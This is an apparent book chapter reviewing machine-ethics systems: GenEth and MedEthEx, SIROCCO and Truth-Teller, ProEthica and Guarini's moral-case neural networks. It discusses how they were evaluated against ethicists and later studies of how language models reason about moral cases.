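| Situation | Take over? | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Prevent imminent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | No | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
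| Driver weaves in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Yes | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds towards a hospital with a passenger | No | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Hay bale ahead, another car close behind, driver starts to brake | Yes | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver far exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Yes | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Person ahead, driver cannot change lanes and has not braked | Yes | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

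GenEth learns by the same kind of inductive logic programming as MedEthEx. After the first case, its principle accepts any action that is no more than one point worse for the driver's autonomy. The case of the weaving driver contradicts this principle, because taking over is right even though it is two points worse for autonomy. The program therefore narrows its first clause and adds a second, which favours any action that does better at staying in lane.

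After six cases, the rule has five clauses. Under the first three, an action is preferable if it does at least one point better at staying in lane, avoiding a collision or preventing imminent harm. The fourth covers an action that does better at keeping to the speed limit and is at most one point worse at preventing imminent harm. The fifth covers any action that is at most one point worse at staying in lane, respecting autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

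Suppose a driver fails to notice a pedestrian, and the car can avoid her only by swerving out of its lane. One clause favours taking over because that better prevents harm, while another favours leaving the driver in control because that better keeps the car in its lane. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other, as MedEthEx did with its two drugs. This happens because no training case set lane-keeping against a person's safety. The fault is worse for a robot than for an adviser, since sorting a list of actions works only if the preferences are consistent. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases could not cover everything a driving system might face. They expected further cases to refine the principle, and GenEth includes a help system that suggests what kind of case to add.

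### The test against five ethicists

Allen, Varner and Zinser had proposed comparing a machine's moral behaviour with that of ordinary people. Anderson and Anderson instead compared GenEth with ethicists, whom they considered the highest standard. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched GenEth's. On every question, a majority of the five agreed with it.

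The agreement figure includes the project's own ethicist, one of the five, who agreed with the system every time. The other four gave 95 matching answers out of 112, about 85 per cent, and the one who agreed least often matched on 21 questions out of 28. With only two options, random guessing would match about half the time.

About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, on which GenEth reproduces the verdicts it was given. An outside ethicist who disagreed with the system on one of these was disagreeing with whoever had supplied the verdict, so the test largely measured how far ethicists agree with one another. Only the remaining questions, about eleven, tested whether the learned principles carry over to new cases, and Anderson and Anderson gave no separate agreement rate for them.

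The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma that the Andersons had chosen for MedEthEx partly because they expected consensus on it. After the test, the Andersons observed that this dilemma was ethically sensitive and that autonomous systems were less likely to work in that domain. They also thought they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. That would probably work, but the ethicists would then have less to work out for themselves, just as the program already has less to work out because it is given the scores.

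### Learning only where ethicists agree

The Andersons thought work on machine ethics could continue despite disagreement among ethicists. In *Robot Be Good*, they wrote that machines should not act autonomously in situations where ethicists have reached no consensus. In *Philosophy Now*, they accepted that this would rule out some uses people might want.

The Andersons had several reasons to expect enough agreement to work with. Most ethicists reject relativism, the view that no answer to a dilemma is correct for everyone, because a relativist cannot criticise a society whose members approve of what it does. The Andersons thought that relativists dwell on unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook how much people agree on, such as the wrongness of slavery. In medicine, doctors, insurers and hospital ethics boards had needed answers to particular cases, and long discussion had produced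 some. The Andersons also expected people to agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. Where ethicists still disagree, the numerical profiles can show whether they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

Relying on expert consensus is a cautious policy, and a sensible one for a machine with a few well-understood tasks. But the consensus can be wrong. The Andersons themselves note that people did not always accept that slavery is wrong. A machine that had learned from an earlier consensus would have learned that consensus's errors and kept them until its teachers changed their minds.

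Experts may also agree with one another more than with the people their machines will serve. *Bioethicists Today* (2024), a survey of 824 American bioethicists, found important differences between their views and those of the US public. It also found that bioethicists' general moral commitments predict their views on particular issues. The second finding poses a difficulty for a method that relies on people agreeing about cases while disagreeing about theory, although the survey asked about abortion, assisted dying and other matters that the Andersons would have left out.

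Leaving out contested cases is a problem for a care robot because it cannot always withdraw when a situation becomes contested. Saying nothing about a missed pill also has consequences for the patient. The robot cannot easily tell when a situation is contested, either. The Andersons wrote that we can find the boundary by seeing where consensus exists, but their learned principles have no output for "ethicists disagree about this". They considered attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases, but left this as a possible extension.

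### How steady are philosophers' verdicts?

The method also assumes that an ethicist's verdict depends on the case and not on how or when someone presents it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral scenarios and varied which came first. The order changed the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

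Perhaps those philosophers had answered too quickly or lacked expertise on the problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested these explanations with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other scenario was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person there. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

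Across all participants, 24 per cent gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45 per cent did so when Push came first. Most of the change came from Switch, whose average rating worsened from 3.2 to 4.2 when it followed one of the other scenarios. Push's average rating stayed between 5.2 and 5.5. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the proportion who rated their two scenarios equally rose from 26 per cent with Switch first to 56 per cent with Switch second. For the other philosophers it rose from 42 to 52 per cent. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but the study found no evidence that specialising in ethics made the order of the scenarios affect philosophers' ratings less.

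Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 and one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 79 per cent took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32 per cent did when the same options were described in terms of people saved. Among the other academics, the share fell from 83 to 43 per cent.

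Half the participants were told to consider other versions of the scenario and other ways of describing it, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the boxcar scenarios, but the order and wording effects were no smaller. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after one order of scenarios and 46 per cent after the other. This difference did not recur in the later study, where the figures were 59 and 62 per cent.

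Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found more mixed results when they tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Only the choice between "saved" and "die" wording clearly changed the philosophers' answers. Laypeople also changed their answers about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards one fisherman, depending on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the one, while the philosophers showed no detectable change. Across all five scenarios, however, the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically reliable.

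These results damage the Andersons' method less than they might seem to, because philosophers' judgments shifted most on a case many people find difficult and much less on Push, where opinion was firmer. Training a machine only on clear cases therefore gives partial protection, an argument for the consensus rule that the Andersons did not make themselves. But GenEth takes its cases one after another from an ethicist, whose earlier answers could influence the later ones. In the GenEth test, the driving questions followed the same order as the training cases. If all five ethicists answered them in that order, any order effect would have pushed them the same way and looked like consensus. Varying the order between judges would have been an easy precaution.

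### The same verdict from utilitarianism

Even steady and correct verdicts might not favour the theory the Andersons built into their systems. They preferred Ross's duties to utilitarianism because the duties allow exceptions that intuition seems to require. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do machines have prima facie duties?*, reply that this begs the question, since a utilitarian can deny that those exceptions are needed. They defend satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the pleasure and suffering it produces. "Satisficing" means that an act need only be good enough, not the best available.

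Lucas and Comstock argue that their theory gives the same verdict as the Andersons' duties in the eldercare case, where a robot must decide when to override a patient's autonomy. An unwanted reminder annoys the patient a little, while a missed dose may cause a lot of suffering, so a robot that calculates pleasure and suffering can also wait at first and speak up later. If the verdicts do match, the robot's good behaviour is no evidence for Ross's theory over a utilitarian one. Evidence would have to come from cases where the theories give different verdicts, such as killing one person to save five. The Andersons relied on intuition in those cases, and a utilitarian may well refuse to treat intuition as decisive there.

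### Delphi and later language models

Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021 and described again in a 2025 journal article, used judgments from a crowd instead of ethicists. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers trained a language model on 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. MedEthEx, by comparison, had learned from four judgments. Delphi also accepts descriptions in ordinary language, so nobody has to score the duties first. It was more robust to small changes in context than the models in the earlier ETHICS study, and many people found its responses to dilemmas intuitive.

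Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting people's moral verdicts is different from reasoning well about ethics. They draw an analogy with a system that predicts how people answer mathematical questions, which would reproduce common mistakes such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers larger. Using ethicists as teachers would remove some popular mistakes, but the system would still learn any mistakes the ethicists share.

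Kilov and colleagues compared people's answers with those of six language models from early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their first experiment, 590 people judged pairs of answers to 12 published moral scenarios. For each scenario, the researchers had picked the best answer from members of the public. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of five skills. GPT-4o had the largest lead at identifying morally relevant features, where judges would prefer its answer an estimated 58 per cent of the time.

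The second experiment added professional philosophers and used new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than humans at identifying the relevant features. Published scenarios usually have the irrelevant details already removed, and the Andersons' rows of numbers are an extreme example of this.

Newer models did better in a direct comparison with philosophers' work. Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers listed the points a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form answers covered surprisingly few of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair and had the models write lists too. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points,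 compared with 68 to 72 per cent for their free-form answers. The models' lists also included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

Much smaller models captured 81 to 86 per cent, and two of them did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Listing relevant considerations may therefore be easier than organising them into a sound answer, a distinction Zhu and Lazar make. They also cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise, meaning how good the advice seemed to readers.

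*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared language models with ordinary human annotators and found nearly the same rate of agreement as the GenEth test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed among themselves. But the models and the annotators relied on different moral grounds for their verdicts. The GenEth test compared only verdicts, so it could not have detected such a difference. However, GenEth can show which clause decided a case and which training cases produced that clause, so the Andersons could have asked their five ethicists whether they accepted the reasons as well.

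## SIROCCO: finding relevant principles through past rulings

The Andersons' programs learned from ethicists' verdicts but not from the explanations experts often write for them. In the 1990s Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, built two programs that work with experts' reasons instead. Truth-Teller, which he wrote with the AI and law researcher Kevin Ashley, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the ethically relevant similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes a problem in engineering ethics and retrieves past rulings and provisions of a professional code that may bear on it. Neither program gives a verdict, whereas MedEthEx tells a doctor what to do.

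Both use case-based reasoning, which means handling a new case by comparing it with similar past cases that have been retrieved. *Case Repositories* (2023) traces the idea to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries who practiced casuistry, examining the circumstances of each case instead of strictly applying a theory. Casuistry later got a bad name because a clever reasoner could use it to reach whatever answer he wanted, but medical ethicists revived it in the 1980s. One of them, Carson Strong, proposed that someone facing a dilemma should find, for each option, a clear case in which that option would be right, and then ask which of these cases the dilemma most resembles.

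Ashley had already built HYPO, the first legal program to reason from actual precedents. It compared trade secret disputes on factors such as how many outsiders the owner had told, since each disclosure weakens the owner's claim. Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2005) point out in *Case-based reasoning and law* that Anglo-American law requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but does not define similarity, and that what counts as similar can depend on the outcome a person wants. The same difficulty applies to ethics.

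### Truth-Teller

In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) work through two dilemmas. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

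People encode each of these stories as a network, because the program does not read the stories themselves. The network contains the person who must decide, the person who would hear the truth, anyone else affected, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Every reason falls under one of four headings, which McLaren and Ashley took from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

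Truth-Teller begins by matching the reasons in the two cases. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and the other teams have a right to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ in detail, but both fall under fairness, so the program pairs them. Terry also has a reason to set the children an example of honesty, which has no counterpart in Victor's case.

The program then judges how strong the reasons are. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It is also stronger if it does better on at least one of four qualities (trust, duty, altruism and being backed by a principle) and worse on none. Victor's reason of fairness beats Terry's because a lawyer's relationship with a client involves more trust and duty than a coach's with opposing players, and the two reasons are equal in every other respect. This rule resembles the common-sense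 inference that settled most of MedEthEx's unseen cases, and it has the same limitation, since it cannot rank two reasons if one involves more trust and the other more altruism.

Finally, the program chooses which similarities and differences to emphasise and describes them in English. Its comparison of Victor and Terry gives arguments on both sides. One is that Victor has the stronger case for honesty because of the trust and duty between him and his client. The other is that Terry has the stronger case because children may learn from him, the team probably gains little from the boy's extra months, and his motives are unselfish, while Victor may hope that honesty will bring him future business.

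Truth-Teller's output changes when the cases have less in common. In another dilemma, a murderer who has killed two of his three former wives asks Josh where the third lives. Truth-Teller reports that this case is hard to compare with Victor's because a life is at stake, and it leaves out the argument about who has the stronger reason to be honest.

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates, on three scales from 1 to 10. The ethicists first graded 20 comparisons of randomly selected pairs, mixed with two that people had written, without knowing which were which. They then graded a set of five comparisons that all involved Victor. The average scores were as follows:

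| Comparisons | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's 20 comparisons beat one of the human texts on all three scales. This encouraged McLaren and Ashley, though they acknowledged that two human texts were too few and that the people and the program had not compared the same pairs of cases. One of the five graders was Carson Strong, whose procedure had helped to inspire the program. The result supports their modest conclusion that Truth-Teller's comparisons are mostly reasonable but not as good as people's.

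Several graders complained that Truth-Teller doesn't consider hypotheticals. An ethicist would probably want to know whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, but the program treats the encoded facts as fixed. The graders also distrusted some of its more abstract matches, such as the one that grouped professional status with financial gain because both are benefits.

### What "public safety" means

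SIROCCO has a harder task because it must find the relevant cases itself. Its material comes from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association whose code of ethics requires engineers, among other things, to put public safety first. An ethics board applies the code to particular situations and publishes its rulings. *Capturing the Dialectic between Principles and Cases* compares the board to a court because it explains its decisions in written opinions that cite both the code and its own earlier cases.

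Almost all engineers agree that public safety matters, but the provision does not tell them whether a particular crack in a wall is serious enough to justify breaking a client's confidence. McLaren (2003) argued in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* that it is difficult, if not impossible, to close this gap with an intensional definition, which states the conditions for a term to apply, such as "A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides." An extensional definition gives instances instead, as a parent does when teaching a child the word "red" by pointing at red things.

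McLaren's central idea was that the board had been defining its principles extensionally. Each time it explained a ruling, it linked a provision to the facts that made that provision relevant. Hundreds of opinions therefore contained the material for a definition of public safety, though nobody had set out to write one.

The Andersons later drew nearly the opposite conclusion for robots. They thought a robot would need a general rule because no list of instances could cover all the choices it might face. SIROCCO, however, needs only enough instances for a new problem to resemble some of them, and a person to judge whether the resemblance matters.

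### Retrieval step by step

Before SIROCCO can help, someone must translate the problem into its Ethics Transcription Language, a restricted vocabulary for describing who did what and in what order. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) explains that the stored cases use an extended version of this language, which can also represent links between provisions and facts. Two people might describe the same events differently, so McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to make descriptions more consistent and tested how much small variations affected the first stage of retrieval.

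An invented example about an engineer, much simpler than the real cases, shows how the method works. Tenants are suing the owner of a block of flats over broken heating. The engineer's case contains five facts: the owner hires her to inspect the building; she inspects it; she discovers that its structure is dangerous, which the lawsuit does not mention; the owner tells her to keep this confidential; and she informs no authority.

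Suppose the case base contains three earlier rulings:

- **Faulty wiring.** An owner hires an engineer to inspect a building, tells him that the wiring is dangerous and asks him to keep this confidential. The engineer informs no authority. He also gives an opinion on electrical work outside his expertise. The board linked public safety to his knowledge of the danger and his silence, and linked the provision on competence to his opinion.
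- **Missed crack.** An owner hires an engineer to inspect a bridge. He finds nothing wrong and informs nobody, but a different engineer later discovers a dangerous crack. The board linked public safety to that engineer's discovery.
- **House sale.** A client hires an engineer to inspect a house and asks for confidentiality, but the engineer sends the report to an estate agent. The board linked the provision on confidentiality to the client's request.

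SIROCCO first searches quickly for past cases that contain the same kinds of fact as the new case, without checking how the facts fit together. It then compares the promising cases with the new one more slowly, using structural mapping. This method pairs the people and events in one case with those in the other and requires the pairs to be consistent.

| Past ruling | Kinds of fact shared | Facts left after mapping | Provision suggested |
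|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring | 5 | 5 | Public safety |
| Missed crack | 4 | 3 | None |
| House sale | 3 | 3 | Confidentiality |

The case of the missed crack is less relevant than its inspection, danger and silent engineer suggest, because that engineer did not know about the danger. When he is paired with the woman in the new case, nothing in his case corresponds to her discovery, so the board's link to public safety does not carry over to hers.

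The links also let the program ignore parts of a ruling that don't apply to the new case. The faulty wiring ruling cites the provision on competence, but the facts behind that citation do not occur in the new case, so SIROCCO leaves that provision out. The engineer receives two conflicting provisions, along with the rulings that connect them to situations like hers. She can then read what the board decided about the wiring and consider whether it matters that she found the danger herself.

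Sometimes even SIROCCO's best match is poor. McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, added three rules that let the program report when it lacks the knowledge to make suggestions. The rules used details of how its matching worked, and experiments showed that they could improve its advice overall. MedEthEx has no such check and applies its clauses to any scores it receives, however little they resemble its training cases.

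### Testing the links

McLaren tested his idea with an ablation experiment, comparing the full SIROCCO program with a version that lacked the experts' links. He measured how well each version predicted which provisions and past cases were relevant to a new problem, using the board's own citations as the standard. The full version did better. In the example, a version without links would include the fact that the faulty wiring ruling cited both public safety and competence, but it could not determine that only public safety applies to the new case.

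SIROCCO also outperformed a full-text retrieval program, which searches for cases that use similar words. This is weaker evidence for extensional definition, because people had already translated SIROCCO's cases into a formal description, while the search program used ordinary text. The ablation removes that difference, so it better tests whether the links help. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, had reported the same advantage over several approaches that did not use the links.

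All these tests treat the board as the authority on relevance, so SIROCCO would score lower for finding a useful precedent that the board had overlooked. Anything the board consistently overlooked would also affect how the program applies the board's principles, much as GenEth would inherit any mistakes that ethicists share.

### Leaving the verdict to people

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) observes that both programs avoid moral judgments and offer information that can help a user decide. McLaren's later chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) describes the obstacles to going further. Abstract principles are poorly suited to formal deduction, and philosophers do not agree on which ethical theory is best. Any of the theories would need simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation before a computer could apply it. People also base ethical decisions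 on premises that nobody fully understands and that are often tied to their religion.

A program that only retrieves material can avoid most of these problems. Two engineers may disagree about whether the woman should report the dangerous building and still agree that public safety and confidentiality are both relevant. But the program still influences the decision. If it had found only the house sale, she might have concluded that her duty was to keep quiet, with no particular reason to suspect that anything was missing.

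This limitation matters much more for a machine that must act. A care robot whose patient refuses a pill could use SIROCCO's method to retrieve one principle about respecting refusals and another about preventing harm, with good precedents for both, and still have no way to choose. Copying the verdict from the most similar past case could produce the wrong answer. Suppose the case base also contains an engineer who was hired, inspected a building, found a danger, was asked to keep it secret and reported it anyway. His case is highly relevant to the woman's because four of the five facts match, but he reported the danger and she stayed silent. A machine that copied the board's approval of his conduct would wrongly classify her silence as ethical. Particularists, who think a feature can count differently from case to case, would expect similar errors even where the facts match more closely.

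Admitting ignorance helps an engineer, who can ask a colleague, more than it helps a care robot, which cannot always withdraw from a decision.

### ProEthica and other systems with language models

SIROCCO needed people to translate every case into its formal language, but language models can now do much of that work. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, which uses the same board's rulings and, like SIROCCO, is meant to assist professionals rather than replace their judgment. Early trials suggested that it could find relevant precedents.

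*ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds explicitly on McLaren's approach. A language model extracts nine kinds of component from a case: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. An ontology, a formal catalogue of concepts and their definitions, restricts what the model may put in each category. A user checks the results after each of three passes.

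The worked example is a ruling about an engineer who used AI to write a report and help draft a design. The system extracted more than 130 items from the ruling, including 18 principles and 18 obligations. It identified a tension between efficiency and competence, listed alternatives the engineer had not pursued, such as hiring a specialist, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents. During the analysis, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes of concept and corrected one causal chain.

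Some of the extracted items still fit the ruling badly. One action reads "Uses AI without verification", but in the questions published with the ruling, NSPE distinguished the report, which the engineer had checked thoroughly, from the design, which the engineer had reviewed only at a high level. One event reads "Client requests AI design", but the board was asked whether the engineer should have told the client about the AI at all, which would be an odd question if the client had requested it. These entries may just be loose labels. But the system retrieves precedents by comparing such items, so an error in one can make it retrieve the wrong cases, as a careless description could in SIROCCO.

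In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) tested retrieval on 119 of the board's cases. ProEthica converts each component of a case, such as its principles or roles, into a separate embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer measure how similar two texts are. A user can search for cases with similar principles or similar roles and see which items produced the match. These structured methods recovered the precedents that the board had cited at 3 to 8 times the rate expected by chance, and did better than embeddings of whole sections of text.

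How useful that is depends on the length of the list. Ten cases picked at random from the other 118 would include about 8 per cent of the cited precedents, so a ten-case list that found them at 3 to 8 times the chance rate would include between a quarter and two-thirds of them. That could save an ethics committee a lot of searching, but it would still have to look for the rest. The result also agrees with McLaren's finding that breaking cases into ethically meaningful parts helps a program find what experts consider relevant.

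*Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes a legal system that follows the idea of extensional definition even more closely. It deals with a Dutch rule about transactions that a debtor made before going bankrupt. A language model extracts the plain facts, such as the dates and whether the debtor got anything in return. For three other parts of the analysis, the system retrieves only judgments labeled with the relevant legal term, so past applications guide how it reads the term. It also fetches the lower courts' decisions in the same dispute, because higher courts often do not repeat the facts to which they apply the term.

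A language model that reads the precedents and also gives the verdict may not follow those precedents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested models that had to approve or deny requests under written rules after seeing similar past cases. When the past cases came without their outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial. Perhaps a doubtful request looks worse beside a good one. Whatever the cause, this shift away from the precedents is the opposite of what a system built on consistent treatment needs. The recorded outcomes had a different effect from the facts, and the size of both effects varied by model. A designer who wants a model to follow precedent therefore has to test how it uses the retrieved cases, as well as whether it retrieves the right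 ones.

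## Neural networks trained on labelled moral cases

Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built small neural networks that give only a verdict on each case, whereas SIROCCO finds precedents and leaves the verdict to a person. He presented his first results at the 2005 symposium. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), he explained that he was using computer models mainly to understand how people reason about ethics, rather than to make machines behave well. He wanted to know how far people need principles for such reasoning.

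### Judging without principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) defines generalists as those who think morality is best understood in terms of moral principles. Particularists deny this. Their chief motive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that principles commonly have exceptions, and the exceptions often have exceptions too. For example, a promise is normally a reason to do what you promised. It may be no reason if a swindler tricked you into making it, but may regain some force if an innocent person has since come to rely on it.

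Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, believes that moral questions have right answers and that people can find them without principles. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles. A child sees a limited number of cases and has to use them to judge new ones. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, took this to mean that a network could generalise to new cases without using general rules, principles or standards.

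A neural network looks like a promising example because it learns a set of connection strengths, none of which is a sentence such as "killing is wrong". MedEthEx's rule, by contrast, consists of clauses that anyone can read.

Whether that amounts to judging without principles depends on what a principle is. In Guarini's terms, if "killing is wrong" is a total standard, Jill acted wrongly if she killed Jack, whatever the circumstances. If it is a contributory standard, the killing counts against her action but may be outweighed by the fact that she was defending herself. Ross's prima facie duties work like this. Guarini prefers a weak version, in which a contributory standard fixes only whether a feature counts for or against an action, and how much it counts can vary from case to case. Dancy rejects both kinds of standard.

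### Jack and Jill

In all of Guarini's cases, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most descriptions add one or more motives or consequences. The network has to answer 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible, as in these examples:

| Case | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent; many innocent lives are saved | 1 |

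Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that Guarini trained his first network on 22 cases and tested it on another 38, which it classified relatively well. However, the network could become biased for or against men or women if the training set did not show Jack and Jill doing the same things and receiving the same verdicts. "Jill" is an input just like "kills", so if Jill happens to do more of the permissible things in the training set, the network can learn to associate "Jill" with permissible actions. MedEthEx could not learn this bias because its designers chose the relevant features themselves and left out the patient's sex. Guarini's network had to learn from the verdicts which features were relevant.

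By 2013, Guarini was using 59 training cases and 267 test cases. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* describes his network, the Moral Case Classifier, which has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Its vocabulary consists of two people, two actions, six motives and eight consequences. It represents each of these 18 items as a different list of eight numbers.

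The network receives a case one phrase at a time, so it needs some way to remember the earlier phrases. After each phrase, it copies the values of its hidden units to 24 context units, which feed them back in with the next phrase. This makes it a simple recurrent network, and the usual equations for one are:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁)

*y*ₜ = *g*(*Vh*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the current phrase, *h*ₜ₋₁ holds the hidden values from the previous phrase, and *y*ₜ is the output. *W*, *U* and *V* are the connection strengths, which training adjusts to bring the output closer to the correct answer. The functions *f* and *g* keep the values within a limited range.

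Guarini compared two ways of training. In straight training, the target output stays at 0 until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case as it unfolds. If Jill kills Jack in self-defence and many innocent people suffer as a result, the network can learn one verdict for the killing in self-defence and another once the suffering is added. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks that could not learn by straight training learned this way. It also gives the network a lot of help, because the targets show how adding a phrase changes the verdict, which is close to showing what that phrase contributes.

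Guarini gives no overall accuracy figure for the 267 test cases, but he reports results for cases in which somebody gains freedom from an imposed burden. The network trained on four cases of killing with this result, all labelled impermissible, and four of allowing to die, all labelled permissible. It then gave the intended answer in all 66 test cases of these two types, which make up about a quarter of the test set. A program could match this with one simple rule that when the result is freedom from a burden, killing is impermissible and allowing to die is permissible.

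### The violinist and the contrast case

Guarini chose these cases because of an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagines that you wake up in hospital after music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your body to a famous violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, since in both cases somebody has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills the fetus.

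One of Guarini's cases represents a very difficult pregnancy, with Jack as the fetus. Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, which spares her nine months of being bedridden and an invasion of her privacy. The network receives "Jill", "kills" and "Jack", then the motive, then the two consequences. After the last phrase, it outputs "impermissible", as it was trained to do.

A person who gives the same answer may change her mind when she hears about the violinist. Guarini's early work concentrated on this kind of revision, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

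1. A network can learn to classify moral cases, including new ones, without anybody giving it a moral rule. To this extent, Dancy's suggestion works.
2. Moral reasoning also involves revising verdicts. A machine would need to do this too, because the people who choose its training cases will get some of them wrong. Guarini thought that leaving out this ability would assume a kind of perfection in the designer.
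3. One way to test a verdict is to find a contrast case, which is very similar but has received a different verdict. The violinist is a contrast case for somebody who thinks that Jill acted wrongly.
4. To keep both verdicts, she has to point to a difference that justifies them, for example that Jill killed someone and the person who walks away only let someone die. In saying that this difference matters, she seems to rely on something general, namely that killing counts against an action in a way that letting die does not.
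5. Revision therefore seems to need principles, at least of the contributory kind, and classification without explicit rules cannot be the whole of moral reasoning.

A particularist will probably object to the fourth step. She can say that killing makes the difference between these two cases without claiming that it would make a difference anywhere else. This is consistent, but it makes her explanation very hard to test. Normally we would look for another pair of cases in which one person kills and another lets someone die, and see whether the difference still seems to matter. If it need not matter there, we can't use the new pair to check her explanation of the first. Guarini claimed only that at least some human reflection appears to need explicit rules.

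Guarini also gave a reason why people revise their views a few cases at a time. With 100 cases, there are about a million possible statements such as "this case is more like that one than like the other". Even 100 such statements allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of true and false. Checking one combination per second would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 10¹⁷ seconds. Nobody can consciously check all their moral judgments against one another, so he thought that someone who admits two cases are similar but treats them differently need only be able to name a difference that justifies it.

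### Inside the network

In his later work, Guarini looked for principles inside the network. After the network has read a case, we can treat the values of its 24 hidden units as a point in a space with 24 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these points vary most. Guarini displayed the first 14 directions by drawing each case as a cone, using its position, size, tilt and colours to represent the case's values along them.

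The direction of greatest variation separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, acting out of revenge and causing many innocent people to suffer generally moved a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, relieving extreme suffering and gaining freedom from a burden moved it towards the permissible end. Guarini had labelled only whole cases, so the network learned this arrangement during training.

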